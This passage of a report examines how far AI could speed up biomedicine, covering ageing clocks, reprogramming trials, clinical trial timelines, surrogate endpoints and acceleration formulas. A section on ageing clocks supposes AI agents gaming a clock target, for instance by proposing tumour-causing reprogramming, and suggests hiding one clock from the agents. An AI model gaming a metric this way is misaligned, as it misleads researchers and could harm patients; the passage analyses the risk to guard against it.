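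### How an ageing clock works

The best-known markers are ageing clocks. Most use DNA methylation, in which small chemical tags attached to DNA help control which genes are active. At some places in the genome, the proportion of cells carrying a tag rises or falls steadily with age.

To build a simple clock, researchers collect blood or tissue from people of known ages and measure methylation at many thousands of sites. They then fit a formula:

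estimated age = b₀ + b₁m₁ + b₂m₂ + ... + bₙmₙ

Here m₁ is the share of cells with a tag at the first site and b₁ is that site's weight. A computer chooses the weights that best match the estimates to the real ages while penalising large weights, which reduces most weights to zero. Steve Horvath's 2013 clock, for example, has nonzero weights at 353 sites. If a 50-year-old's sample gives an estimate of 55, researchers say the person is biologically five years older than their calendar age.

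A perfect clock of this kind would be useless, because it would always give the person's chronological age. Researchers therefore trained later clocks on measures of health. PhenoAge estimates a score based on blood tests that predict death. GrimAge estimates the risk of death from methylation patterns that reflect smoking and the levels of certain blood proteins. DunedinPACE estimates how fast a person is ageing now. To build it, researchers followed about 1,000 people born in the same New Zealand city in 1972 and 1973, recorded how 19 measures of their health changed between ages 26 and 45, and looked for methylation patterns at 45 that matched the pace of decline.

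These clocks predict illness and death in large groups, but they may not correctly measure the effect of a treatment. A methylation pattern may predict death because it contributes to the body's decline, because it results from that decline, or because something else causes both. Smoking, for instance, damages the lungs and changes methylation in blood cells. A compound that reversed only the methylation changes would lower a smoker's GrimAge without repairing the lungs. Some changes with age may even be protective responses to damage, in which case reversing them would harm the patient while improving the clock's reading.

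Keys and colleagues conclude that researchers can learn about health from a change in a clock only if the clock measures something on the causal path to disease. They find little evidence that clocks do, and regard them as exploratory for now. Regulators would need much stronger proof before accepting a clock as a surrogate endpoint.

### When the clocks disagreed

The CALERIE trial shows how hard the readings are to interpret. Eating much less lengthens the lives of mice and rats, so researchers in the United States tested calorie restriction in 220 healthy adults without obesity, aged 21 to 50. They asked about two-thirds of the volunteers to cut their calories by 25 per cent for two years, while the rest ate as usual. The dieters managed a cut of about 12 per cent on average.

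Waziry and colleagues applied three ageing clocks to the stored blood samples and published the results in *Nature Aging* in 2023. DunedinPACE indicated that the dieters were ageing 2 to 3 per cent more slowly, while PhenoAge and GrimAge showed no significant effect.

One explanation is that the diet did slow ageing and only DunedinPACE was sensitive enough to detect it. Someone who ages 3 per cent more slowly for two years ends up about three weeks younger than they would have been. PhenoAge and GrimAge estimate the ageing accumulated over a lifetime, and their readings vary by years from person to person, so a three-week difference would be almost impossible to detect.

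Another explanation is that DunedinPACE mostly measured the effects of weight loss. The 19 measures behind it include body mass index, cholesterol and blood sugar, which all tend to improve with weight loss. These improvements are good for the heart but may have little to do with the rest of ageing. Austad and colleagues also point out that the volunteers did not exercise much, so the diet's benefits may not extend to people who do.

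The trial cannot distinguish between these explanations, because most of the volunteers will not die for decades. Studies of monkeys, which age faster, have not settled the question either. Rhesus macaques on restricted diets lived longer in one long study but not in another, perhaps because the second study's comparison group was already fairly lean.

### What agents would find if they searched for a younger clock

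Amodei guesses that ageing research may most need "reliable, non-Goodhart-able biomarkers". Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. With a biomarker that stayed reliable even as a target, scientists could test a drug in months instead of waiting for deaths.

A small calculation shows why ordinary clocks would be risky targets. Suppose each candidate compound changes a clock's reading in two unrelated ways, through a real effect on health and through an effect on the clock alone. Across compounds, both effects are normally distributed with a mean of zero. The standard deviation is one year of biological age for the health effect and three years for the clock-only effect. Agents test many compounds and pick the one that gives the youngest clock reading.

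In a search of 1,000 compounds, the top scorer will typically lower the clock's reading by about ten years, of which only one is a real benefit. In a search of a million, it will lower the reading by about 15 years, of which one and a half are real, so searching a thousand times as many compounds adds half a year of benefit and more than four years of error. Agents that design compounds to lower the clock could produce more misleading results than a random search, because they can look for the easiest way to change the reading. Some cancer drugs, for example, strip methyl tags from DNA throughout the genome, so they could shift a methylation clock whatever their effect on ageing.

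The largest known reversal of an ageing clock is also dangerous. Returning an adult cell to a stem-cell state lowers its reading on Horvath's clock to about zero, but when scientists did this in living mice, the animals developed tumours. An AI agent instructed only to make the clock read as young as possible would have a strong reason to propose doing this.

As precautions, researchers could judge compounds by clocks that use different kinds of data, keep one clock hidden from the agents, and test the best-scoring compounds for their effects on strength, memory and kidney function. Austad and colleagues instead looked for features shared by mice whose lives scientists had lengthened through diets, drugs and mutations, and proposed 12 of them as "aging rate indicators". Because these indicators come from methods that lengthened life, there is more reason to trust them than a clock to show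 whether a new treatment works. But most of the evidence comes from mice. Checking the indicators in people would require a treatment known to slow human ageing, and researchers don't have one yet, partly because they lack checked indicators to help them find it.

### What AI has contributed

So far AI has contributed mainly to the early stages of this research. In August 2025 OpenAI and Retro Biosciences, a company that aims to add ten years to healthy human life, announced that a model had redesigned two of the four proteins that Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory identified in 2006 as able to turn adult cells into stem cells. The original proteins work slowly and in only a small fraction of cells.

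OpenAI had trained a small model, GPT-4b micro, on protein sequences, structures and biological text. Retro's scientists used it to design new versions of the protein SOX2, which they tested in human skin cells. More than 30 per cent did better than the natural protein, although they differed from it by over 100 amino acids on average. The scientists then used the model to redesign KLF4, another of the four reprogramming proteins, with a success rate near 50 per cent. Together, the best versions of the two proteins raised the activity of certain stem-cell markers more than 50-fold, and treated cells showed fewer signs of DNA damage.

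This is impressive protein design, but the figure of 50 describes markers in cells in a dish. Those markers show that the cells are becoming stem cells, not that a skin cell, let alone a person, has become younger. The companies also have an interest in the result, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, invested 180 million dollars in Retro.

AI agents have also begun to search existing data on ageing. *Autonomous AI Agents Discover Aging Interventions from Millions of Molecular Profiles*, a 2025 preprint by Ying and colleagues, describes ClockBase Agent, which applies more than 40 ageing clocks to published experiments. Most of the scientists who ran those experiments were studying something other than ageing. The agents reviewed 43,602 comparisons between treated and untreated samples and found over 500 treatments that seemed to lower biological age.

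This search is similar to the one in the calculation above, so the follow-up matters more than the list of candidates. Ying and colleagues gave old mice ouabain, a leading candidate, and reported that the mice became frail more slowly and had better heart function. This is fairly good evidence because the results don't depend on an ageing clock. However, ouabain is a plant poison, and mice tolerate far more of it than people do because it binds only weakly to their version of the protein it blocks. The agents found something worth studying in mice, but it may not lead to a drug for people.

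### Reprogramming in people

Researchers hope to avoid tumours through partial reprogramming, in which they switch on some of Yamanaka's proteins for a limited time. They aim to make a cell work like a younger one without losing its identity, so that a nerve cell remains a nerve cell.

The first human trial of cellular reprogramming has begun. It tests ER-100, a gene therapy from Life Biosciences, which the Harvard geneticist David Sinclair cofounded. ER-100 carries three of the four reprogramming genes. *First Human Cellular Reprogramming Trial Cleared by the FDA* traces the treatment to experiments in which Sinclair's team restored vision in rodents with severe optic nerve injuries. In January 2026 the FDA allowed the company to test it in people with two age-related diseases of that nerve. The agency had only given permission for a trial, although some headlines called this approval, including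 *As billionaires chase immortality, this startup cofounded by a Harvard genetics professor* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

The company announced on 9 June that it had treated its first patient (Brueck, 2026, *The First-Ever Reverse-Aging Drug Was Just Injected Into a Human*). Refractor's *Anti-aging gene therapy makes old cells young again in landmark human trial* reports that the Phase I study will have about 18 participants, each receiving one injection in the eye. The company chose the eye partly because it is fairly self-contained, which should limit the harm if something goes wrong.

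The study is too small to provide more than weak evidence of whether the treatment improves sight. If it does, doctors will have a way to repair one kind of nerve cell, but most of the problem will remain unsolved. Rejuvenating a whole person would mean delivering the genes to many organs, with the right dose in each, and watching for cancer for years afterwards.

### How far lifespan could rise

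Amodei's guess of 150 years goes far beyond anything in these experiments. Besides the trend in life expectancy, he cites turtles that live 200 years and drugs that have increased the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent. The turtles show that an animal's body can last that long, but they evolved to do so, and it doesn't follow that a drug could make a human body last as long. The rat figure is also well above what the Interventions Testing Program has found in mice. The program's best result is a 29 per cent increase in median lifespan, in males given rapamycin and another drug, acarbose.

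In adults, the risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years, so halving the risk at every age gives people about eight more years. Raising life expectancy from 80 to 150, as Amodei has in mind, would require halving the risk almost nine times, a cut of about 400-fold. If deaths from every cause fell by 95 per cent at every age, the reduction he expects for cancer, life expectancy would be about 115. Ending cancer alone would add only about three years, because people who escape it soon face heart disease, dementia and other risks that also rise with age.

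A treatment that slowed ageing would act on all these risks together, so it could achieve more than cures for separate diseases. But slowing ageing alone would help the old much less than the young. If a 60-year-old who would otherwise have died at 82 aged at half speed from now on, they would live to about 104, and they would need to become biologically younger to reach 150.

Demographers doubt that life expectancy is still rising at its earlier pace. In 2024 Olshansky and colleagues examined Hong Kong and the countries with the longest-lived populations, and found that gains in life expectancy had slowed since 1990. They think it unlikely that more than 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men will reach 100 this century unless medicine can slow ageing. Amodei argues that smooth trends are often the sum of very different advances, and that human scientists would probably have found a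 way to continue this one.

The biological objection is that humans may already be near their maximum lifespan, which AARP gives as 115 to 120 years. Jeanne Calment died at 122 in 1997, and nobody is known to have lived longer, although far more people now reach 100. *Extending maximal human lifespan*, a chapter from the Weizmann Institute, models ageing as a process in which sources of damage multiply until the body's repair systems can no longer keep up. It also notes that humans, already the longest-lived primates, might be close to a natural limit. In the same model, though, evolution has produced a ten-million-fold difference between yeast and humans in how fast those sources multiply. The limit therefore seems to depend on how human bodies are built, which medicine might in principle change, though nobody yet knows how.

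Much of this dispute has little to do with AI. At Davos in January 2025, Amodei said that if doubling the human lifespan would take 100 years of ordinary research, AI might deliver it in five to ten (PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*). Someone could accept his claims about the speed of AI and still doubt that ordinary research would double lifespan in a century.

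He also concedes that scientists might double lifespan within ten years without knowing it, since nobody would yet have lived long enough to show it. But they could detect a large effect much sooner. About 5 per cent of 80-year-olds die each year, so in a three-year trial with 1,000 treated and 1,000 untreated 80-year-olds, about 140 of the untreated people would die. If the treatment halved the risk, about 70 of the treated people would die. This would be better evidence than any ageing clock can now provide, though it would not prove that anyone could live to 150.

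## Clinical trials

Testing a drug in people usually takes longer than all the earlier work on it, and most candidates fail at this stage. AI could help by making trials more efficient or by supplying better drugs to test. Much of the debate is about whether better drugs would also make trials faster.

### How long trials take, and how many drugs pass

*Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022) examined 405 drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2020, and none that failed. The median time from the first study in people to approval, including the FDA's review, was 8.3 years, which is the figure OpenAI cites. If developing a drug takes 12 to 15 years in total, the work before the first study in people takes about four to seven.

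IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First-in-Human to Approval* (2026) gives a more recent and higher estimate, a median of 10 years for 2025. IQVIA sells trial services, so it has an interest in telling companies that their trials are slow. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) gives IQVIA's figures as 9.7 years for 2023 and 8.9 for 2024. The figures shifted by about a year between consecutive years, so they are weak evidence of a long-term trend. IQVIA may also count different drugs from Brown and colleagues.

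OpenAI's success rate of 7.9 per cent comes from a report by BIO, the American biotechnology trade association, on 9,704 development programmes between 2011 and 2020. A programme is one drug for one disease, so a drug that fails in asthma and succeeds in eczema counts once as a failure and once as a success. About 52 per cent of programmes passed Phase I, 29 per cent of those passed Phase II, and 58 per cent of those that passed Phase II also passed Phase III. Regulators then approved 91 per cent of the applications. Programmes fail most often in Phase II because it is usually the first real test of whether the drug treats the disease. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024) puts the overall rate at 6.7 per cent for 2014 to 2023.

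### Where the time goes

IQVIA's *Therapeutic Areas Driving Clinical Trial Growth* (2026) reports that the median time to enrol a trial's patients rose to more than 16 months in 2025, mostly because of cancer trials. The other times in the table are rough estimates and vary greatly between diseases.

| Step | Typical time | What AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to start | Weeks to months | Writing the plan and answering reviewers' questions |
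| Recruitment | More than a year | Choosing hospitals and finding eligible patients in medical records |
| Treatment | Days to years | Very little, unless the new drug works faster |
| Follow-up | Weeks to decades | Only the wait for an outcome that an earlier measurement can predict |
| Analysis and review | About a year | Cleaning data, writing the application and checking it |

Suppose a trial takes 3 months to start, 16 to recruit its patients, 12 to treat and follow the last of them, 3 to analyse and 10 to get through review, for a total of 44 months. If AI halved every step except treatment and follow-up, the total would fall to 28 months, and if AI made the other steps instantaneous, the trial would still take 12 months.

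Companies also lose time between trials, while they study the results, plan the next phase and raise money. IQVIA lists these gaps among the main causes of delay. Agents could shorten the planning, though investors and company boards would still take time to decide.

OpenAI cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that AI tools could shorten the clinical phase by more than 20 per cent. A 20 per cent cut would reduce it from 8.3 years to about 6.6, a valuable saving but much smaller than the one Amodei envisions.

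### Would better drugs make trials fast?

Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it does more good than harm. A drug that works very well is easier to judge. He cites the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which took nine months when he thinks two would have been enough. He expects good AI-designed drugs to take about a year from start to finish. He writes that medicine could still change radically within 5 to 10 years if companies tested many drugs at once and needed only a few attempts at each problem.

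Ruxandra Teslo argues in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that a drug's chance of success is separate from the speed of its trial. AI may raise the chance of success, but the people running a trial must still find patients, ship the drug, satisfy regulators and wait for the outcome. Teslo, who co-founded a project that campaigns for faster trials, thinks AI can help with these tasks only slightly unless the rules change.

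Teslo was responding to a February 2026 interview in which, by her account, Amodei speculated that trials would take a year. In the transcript, the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, supposes a year, and Amodei says only that trials will go much faster than people are used to, "but not infinitely fast". However, Amodei had given the one-year figure in his essay, so Teslo is answering a view he holds.

The COVID-19 vaccines are an unusual case. *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases*, a study of European approvals, gives a clinical development time of eight months for the fastest of them and a median of 7.3 years for all the products it covers. The vaccines worked well, and the virus was spreading so quickly that the trials had enough cases within months. Governments paid for factories before the results were known, and companies overlapped phases that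 they normally run in sequence. Even so, Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled more than 43,000 people to observe 170 cases of illness. The United States first authorised their vaccine for emergency use and fully approved it eight months later.

Elexacaftor, a drug for cystic fibrosis, is a better guide to what a very good ordinary drug can do. It greatly improves patients' breathing, and doctors can measure the improvement within weeks. Brown and colleagues report that elexacaftor took 1,043 days (just under three years) to go from permission for the first trial to approval. The same company's earlier cystic fibrosis drugs had each taken more than 2,000 days. Of the 405 drugs in the study, only osimertinib, a lung cancer treatment, was faster, at 984 days. Highly effective drugs can therefore be approved much faster than average, as Amodei says, but even these two took nearly three times as long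 as he predicts.

### What a larger effect changes

Amodei and Teslo are partly discussing different things, since Teslo discusses the probability that a drug works and Amodei discusses how well it works. A company may be almost certain that a drug prevents one heart attack in 20 and still need a very large trial to prove it, because the effect is small.

A standard formula shows how the size of the effect matters. Let p₁ be the share of untreated patients who have a bad outcome during the trial and p₂ the share of treated patients who do. For a 90 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, each of the two groups needs about n patients:

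n = 10.5 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The table applies this to a disease that worsens within a year in 20 per cent of untreated patients. It assumes that hospitals recruit 200 patients a month and follow each for a year.

| Patients who worsen on the drug | Total patients needed | Months to recruit | Months until the last patient finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 16,000 | 80 | 92 |
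| 15% | 2,400 | 12 | 24 |
| 10% | 525 | 3 | 15 |
| 2% | 120 | Under 1 | 13 |

A trial of a drug that prevents half of the bad outcomes needs about a thirtieth as many patients as a trial of one that prevents a tenth. This strongly supports Amodei's point. But once a trial needs fewer than a few hundred patients, the year of follow-up takes up nearly all the remaining time, so an even better drug would make the trial almost no shorter.

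### The osteoporosis case

Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, which makes bones fragile, mostly in women after menopause. Researchers can imitate it well in a rat by removing its ovaries. Drug tests in these rats predict results in people so reliably that 83.7 per cent of Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8 per cent across all diseases. Despite this success rate and how common the disease is, Teslo counts only two osteoporosis drugs in late-stage development.

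She blames the cost of the trials. Companies have to show that a drug prevents fractures, which are infrequent even among people at high risk and depend on falls as well as bone strength. Phase III trials typically follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost 500 million to a billion dollars.

If 2 per cent of untreated women break a hip within three years and a drug prevents 40 per cent of those fractures, a trial needs about 10,300 women. A drug that prevented 90 per cent would need only 1,400, each followed for three years. For this second drug, enrolling about 4,300 women would shorten follow-up to one year, provided that the drug worked immediately. Enrolling more patients can therefore shorten a trial to some extent, but not if the benefit takes years to appear.

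Raising the chance of success would save much less money than making trials smaller. If a trial costs 750 million dollars and 83.7 per cent of trials succeed, companies spend about 900 million on trials for each success. If they could predict perfectly which trials would succeed, they would spend 750 million. Halving the size of each trial could save nearly half of the 900 million.

Cost probably does not fully explain the lack of investment. Osteoporosis already has effective drugs, some of them cheap generics, and a new drug would have to improve on them to compete. The existing drugs also make trials larger. Doctors cannot ethically give a placebo to people at high risk of fracture when a good treatment exists, and proving that a new drug beats a good treatment takes more patients than proving that it beats a placebo.

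Teslo cites broader evidence that slow trials discourage investment. A 2015 study of cancer research found that blood cancers attracted 112 per cent more private investment than solid tumours. The FDA accepts quick measurements instead of survival in about 92 per cent of approvals for blood cancers, but in only about half of those for solid tumours. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market a year sooner would raise investment by 7 to 23 per cent. If AI improves drugs without shortening trials, Teslo expects investment to shift away from ageing and towards diseases whose trials produce quick results.

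### Harms that small or short trials miss

The smallest trial in the table gives the drug to 60 people. If a side effect occurs in 1 patient in 100, researchers running a trial of that size are more likely than not to see no cases. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that occurs in 1 patient in 1,000, they must treat about 3,000 people. These numbers don't depend on the size of the drug's benefit.

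International guidelines recommend testing a drug for long-term treatment of a condition that isn't life-threatening in about 1,500 people before approval, including at least 100 who take it for a year. A treatment for ageing would probably need more testing, since healthy people might take it for decades and would accept less risk than someone with cancer.

Detecting late harms also takes time. Adding patients to a one-year trial will not reveal a cancer that takes five years to develop. Merck's osteoporosis drug odanacatib worked so well that in 2012 the company ended its trial of 16,000 women early. Further follow-up and a closer review of the cases showed that the drug raised the risk of stroke by about a third, and Merck abandoned it in 2016.

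### The record of AI-designed drugs

"AI-designed" has no agreed definition. In the strictest sense, it means that AI proposed the molecule itself. Looser definitions also include old drugs that AI matched to new diseases, drugs whose target AI identified, and sometimes anything from a company that calls itself AI-driven. The label can be stretched even further. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* notes that Moderna used ordinary machine learning to develop its cancer vaccine, but calls it "a huge stretch" to cite the vaccine as evidence that AI now discovers such treatments. The vaccine was in trials before ChatGPT existed.

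Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, meets the strict definition because AI helped choose both its target, a protein called TNIK, and its chemical structure. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. OpenAI reports that Insilico took 18 months to find the target and a candidate drug, and under 30 months to reach Phase I.

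Insilico published the Phase IIa results in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. The trial, whose main purpose was to test safety, gave 71 patients in China one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could forcefully breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres among the 18 on the highest daily dose and fell by 20 among the 17 on placebo. This is encouraging, because the disease normally makes breathing steadily worse. But the ranges of uncertainty around the two averages overlap, so the difference may be due to chance, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether patients live longer.

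*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) counts drugs from AI-focused companies, using a fairly broad definition. By the end of 2023, 21 of the 24 drugs that had finished Phase I (88 per cent) had succeeded, as had 4 of the 10 that had finished Phase II (40 per cent). The industry averages for 2011 to 2020 were 52 per cent in Phase I and 29 per cent in Phase II. Because only ten drugs had finished Phase II, the true success rate for that phase could plausibly be anywhere between about 12 and 74 per cent. IQVIA (2026) gives a lower Phase I rate, 75 per cent, for "AI-enabled" programmes at small drug companies over the latest three years.

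Success in Phase I mostly means that people tolerated the drug and the company chose to continue. AI may well be making safer molecules, since chemists can train models on the properties that make drugs toxic. But a young company with one or two products and impatient investors has a strong reason to continue. Phase II is a better test of whether AI's predictions about disease are right, but the numbers there are too small to show an advantage. Exscientia took less than 12 months to design the first AI-made molecule to enter human trials, but its partner dropped the drug after Phase I.

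OpenAI reports that no AI-discovered or AI-designed drug had passed Phase III by mid-2025. Whether one has since depends on the definition. In December 2025, the Japanese company Takeda announced that zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, had met its main goals in two Phase III trials. Chemists designed it with software that combines physics simulations with machine learning, but other companies already knew its target, so it does not meet a strict definition of an AI-discovered drug. As of early October 2026, no regulator appears to have approved a drug that meets the strict definition.

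### Surrogate endpoints

Wider use of surrogate endpoints is the reform that could save the most time. Trials of blood pressure drugs, for example, measure blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes. For accelerated approval, the surrogate need only be reasonably likely to predict benefit, but the company must then confirm the benefit in a further trial. Brown and colleagues found that drugs with accelerated approval spent about three fewer years in development, after adjusting for other factors. *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times*, which covers approvals from 2015 to 2022, reports median development times of 4.9 years for drugs with accelerated approval and 7.2 years for drugs that used no expedited program. These times exclude the FDA's review.

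People in the trials keep the usual protections. The extra risk falls on later patients, who may take a drug that improves a surrogate measurement but does not help them. In the 1980s, doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide to suppress irregular heartbeats after heart attacks, expecting this to prevent sudden death. When researchers later tested the drugs against a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo. AI agents that search for drugs to improve a surrogate could make such failures more common, for the same reason that they could mislead researchers who rely on ageing clocks.

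Agents could also help find better surrogate endpoints by comparing early measurements with later outcomes across many trials. But Teslo says analysis wasn't the main obstacle in the 12-year effort to get regulators to accept bone density in place of fractures. The data were scattered among companies, nobody had much incentive to pay for work that would benefit every competitor, and the approval process was slow and opaque.

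### Australia's notification scheme

Before a company first tests a drug in people in the United States, it needs approval from an ethics board and must give the FDA 30 days to object. In Australia, an ethics committee reviews most early trials and the company only has to notify the regulator, which can inspect or stop a trial. Teslo reports that trials there start about twice as fast as in the United States, though her evidence is informal interviews with people in the industry.

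She wants the FDA to adopt this approach for most Phase I trials of conventional drugs and keep full review for riskier treatments, such as new gene therapies. Starting a few months earlier would barely shorten a ten-year programme, but she argues that AI models learn mainly from cell and animal data, and small early trials are the quickest way to give them data from people. If each round of human data improves the next drug, the few months saved in each round add up.

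Volunteers would still have an ethics review and the right to refuse or withdraw, but they would lose the regulator's independent check before the first dose. Two reviews do not guarantee safety. In 2006, six men in London suffered organ failure after receiving a new antibody in a trial that a regulator and an ethics committee had both approved. But committees that took over the FDA's role would need expertise in toxicology that many of them lack. They could also have too little time for each review if agents produced ten times as many drugs.

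### Adaptive trials and simulated patients

In an adaptive trial, researchers can drop a dose that isn't working, add a new drug or stop when the answer is clear, following rules they set in advance. Britain's RECOVERY trial, which tested several COVID-19 treatments at once, showed within about three months that the cheap steroid dexamethasone saved lives. Such trials suit Amodei's argument well, because nobody knows in advance which drugs are strong enough to need only a short trial. Researchers can plan a trial of ordinary length and end it early if the drug works exceptionally well.

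Stopping a trial early benefits participants because fewer of them receive an inferior treatment. But repeatedly checking the results makes researchers more likely to mistake a chance difference for a real one. Five checks at the usual 5 per cent threshold raise that risk to about 14 per cent, so researchers must use stricter thresholds. Stopping early also leaves less time to detect late harms unless the company keeps following the patients, as in the odanacatib trial.

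Simulated control patients could reduce the number of people on placebo. A model trained on past trials predicts how each participant would fare without the drug. If researchers still assign some people to placebo at random, they can use these predictions to adjust for some of the natural variation between patients. When the predictions have a correlation of R with actual results, the trial needs about (1 − R²) times as many patients as it would without them. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number by 25 per cent, but a correlation of 0.3 reduces it by only 9 per cent. Random assignment keeps the comparison fair even if the model is poor, though the trial then needs more patients than it would with a good model.

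Replacing the placebo group entirely with a model's predictions would save far more time and give every volunteer the new drug. But any error in the predictions would then affect the trial's result. If care has improved since the trials the model was trained on, it will predict that untreated patients do worse than they now would, and a useless drug will look effective. Researchers may have to accept this risk for very rare diseases, but for common ones a randomised placebo group is well worth the extra time.

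### What regulators have changed

The FDA began using AI in its own reviews in May 2025 and has issued guidance for companies that use AI in drug development. In December 2025 it accepted AIM-NASH, an AI tool that helps doctors score liver biopsies in trials. OpenAI presents these changes as signs that regulators are adapting. If people check the AI's output, the changes should make some steps faster and more consistent without removing any protection. They do not shorten treatment or follow-up.

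In 2025 the FDA introduced vouchers for drugs it considers national priorities, and it aims to cut their review time from about ten months to one or two. This doesn't affect trial participants, but it gives reviewers less time to find problems before a drug reaches other patients. Amodei, who wants deeper reform, told Patel that AI will discover drugs so quickly that the approval process will "get jammed up", and that much of the process exists because drugs used to barely work.

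In February 2026 the FDA's leaders said they would normally require one convincing Phase III trial, with supporting evidence, instead of two. This spares thousands of volunteers a second trial, but raises a useless drug's chance of passing by luck from about 1 in 1,600 to about 1 in 40. If half the drugs entering Phase III work and each trial detects 90 per cent of those, only about 3 per cent of the drugs that pass a single trial will be useless. If only one in ten works, because companies are testing many weak AI-generated candidates, the share rises to 20 per cent. With two trials, it would stay below 1 per cent.

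## How much faster the whole process could become

AI agents can do some kinds of analysis hundreds of times faster than people, but a project that also includes experiments and trials speeds up far less. To estimate the overall speedup, researchers have to separate the time that AI can shorten from the time it can't.

### A formula for total time

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, propose a simple formula:

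total time = (compressible time ÷ acceleration factor) + incompressible time

The acceleration factor is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. Incompressible time is time that more intelligence cannot shorten, such as the time cells take to grow.

The researchers, from the Medical University of Vienna, apply the formula to an imaginary project of 36 months, about the length of a PhD. It has 24 months of cognitive work, which covers everything from reading the literature to getting the paper published, and 12 months of physical work in the laboratory. Three of the laboratory months are incompressible. If a very advanced AI made the cognitive work 100 times faster and the rest of the physical work 25 times faster, the project would take:

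24/100 + 9/25 + 3 = 0.24 + 0.36 + 3 = 3.6 months

That is ten times faster than before. The table gives their results for other combinations, in months.

| Cognitive work | Physical work at today's speed | Physical work 2 times faster | Physical work 25 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's speed | 36 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| 2 times faster | 24 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| 100 times faster | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

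Thinking 100 times faster without better laboratories would make the project only three times faster. Hebenstreit and colleagues think current AI could double the speed of both thinking and laboratory work, which would shorten the project to 19.5 months.

The three incompressible months are 8 per cent of the original project but 83 per cent of the fastest version. Even infinitely fast AI and robots would only reduce the total from 3.6 months to 3. The length of the biological wait therefore matters far more than whether cognitive work speeds up by a factor of 50 or 500. With six incompressible months instead of three, the project would be less than six times faster. A mouse lifespan study with a year of planning and analysis and three years of waiting for the mice to die would be only 1.3 times faster.

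### Where the factors come from

Hebenstreit and colleagues collected 20 acceleration factors from 16 publications. Of the eight for cognitive work, five are between 1.3 and 3, and three are between 130 and 225. The researchers chose a factor of 2 to represent current AI and 100 for future AI.

The three high values rest on rough comparisons. One compares the PaperQA2 system, which wrote Wikipedia-style articles in about 8 minutes each, with a human time of 10 to 40 hours, taken from a 2008 newsletter in which Wikipedia editors discussed writing the site's best articles. Another compares a five-minute analysis of gene activity with the 10 to 12 hours that two university facilities give for such work. The highest compares a system that completed computational research projects in about 8 hours with people, who take 7 to 14 weeks.

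The 12 values for physical work range from 1.5 to 100, and several don't measure the speed of a single experiment. For example, a robotic chemist performed 688 experiments in eight days. A person would have needed about half a day for each, so the robot was roughly 40 times faster overall. But it handled 16 samples at once and worked around the clock, and no single experiment finished 40 times sooner.

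Three more of the 12 values come from one protein engineering project, but only the first was observed. The project took six months, which was at best twice as fast as usual. Its researchers thought that better planning could have cut this to two months, and that continuous operation could cut it to one or two weeks.

Emerald Cloud Lab, which sells access to an automated laboratory, supplied two of the other values. It claims to produce publishable data 90 times faster than usual, but only to halve the time to publication. The company has a commercial interest in both numbers being high, yet even by its own account, most of the speedup on one task is lost over a whole project.

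### What eight researchers thought

The Vienna team also asked eight biomedical researchers whether the high factors would have been realistic for projects they had led. Seven thought 25 was too high for carrying out experiments, and seven thought 100 was too high for generating hypotheses. All seven who answered the question about experimental design thought 100 was too high for that too. But five of the eight found a factor of 100 plausible for data analysis.

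One researcher needed blood samples from 200 people, and another had to measure an effect three months after an intervention. A third said a team had spent 12 months optimising the wrong thing, and wasn't sure that an AI with human-level judgment would have avoided the mistake. All eight researchers rated the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools as at least a moderate limit.

Eight people gave timelines for their own projects, which took 72 months on average, including 20 months of experiments. If the experiments had taken just as long and everything else had taken no time, the projects would have been 3.6 times faster, though eight people are too few to represent a whole field.

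Ethics approval and publication took another 16 months, or 22 per cent of the total. Hebenstreit and colleagues count these steps as cognitive work, although much of the time is waiting. In one study they cite, peer review took 17 weeks, while reviewers typically spend about six hours on each review. If committees and journals kept their present pace, about eight months of the 36-month project could not be shortened, and the project would be about three times faster instead of ten. Scientists can partly avoid the wait for publication by posting a paper online before review, but they can't start a study on people until an ethics committee approves it.

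The formula could also underestimate the speedup. It assumes that scientists carry out the same steps as now, only faster. An AI with better judgment might skip the 12 months spent on the wrong thing, and an accurate simulation might replace some experiments. Hebenstreit and colleagues leave out such changes because they are hard to predict.

### From the laboratory to an approved drug

This calculation assumes that developing a drug takes 13.5 years, the middle of OpenAI's range of 12 to 15, and that clinical trials and review take up 8.3 of those years. If AI cut the time for all the earlier work to zero, the drug would still take 8.3 years, making the process only 1.6 times as fast. The table shows the effect of also shortening trials and review.

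| Clinical part | Years | Overall gain if earlier work takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| Today's median | 8.3 | 1.6-fold |
| A fifth shorter, as McKinsey estimates | 6.6 | 2-fold |
| As fast as elexacaftor, the cystic fibrosis drug | 2.9 | 4.7-fold |
| One year, as Amodei expects for very good drugs | 1 | 13.5-fold |

A tenfold gain for a single drug therefore depends almost entirely on the trials. Faster discovery alone would speed up the whole process much less than it speeds up discovery. Hebenstreit and colleagues count Insilico Medicine's 18-month discovery of its lung drug, rentosertib, as more than three times faster than usual. If AI made all the work before trials three times faster, the 13.5 years would fall to 10, making the whole process 1.35 times faster.

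### One drug or many

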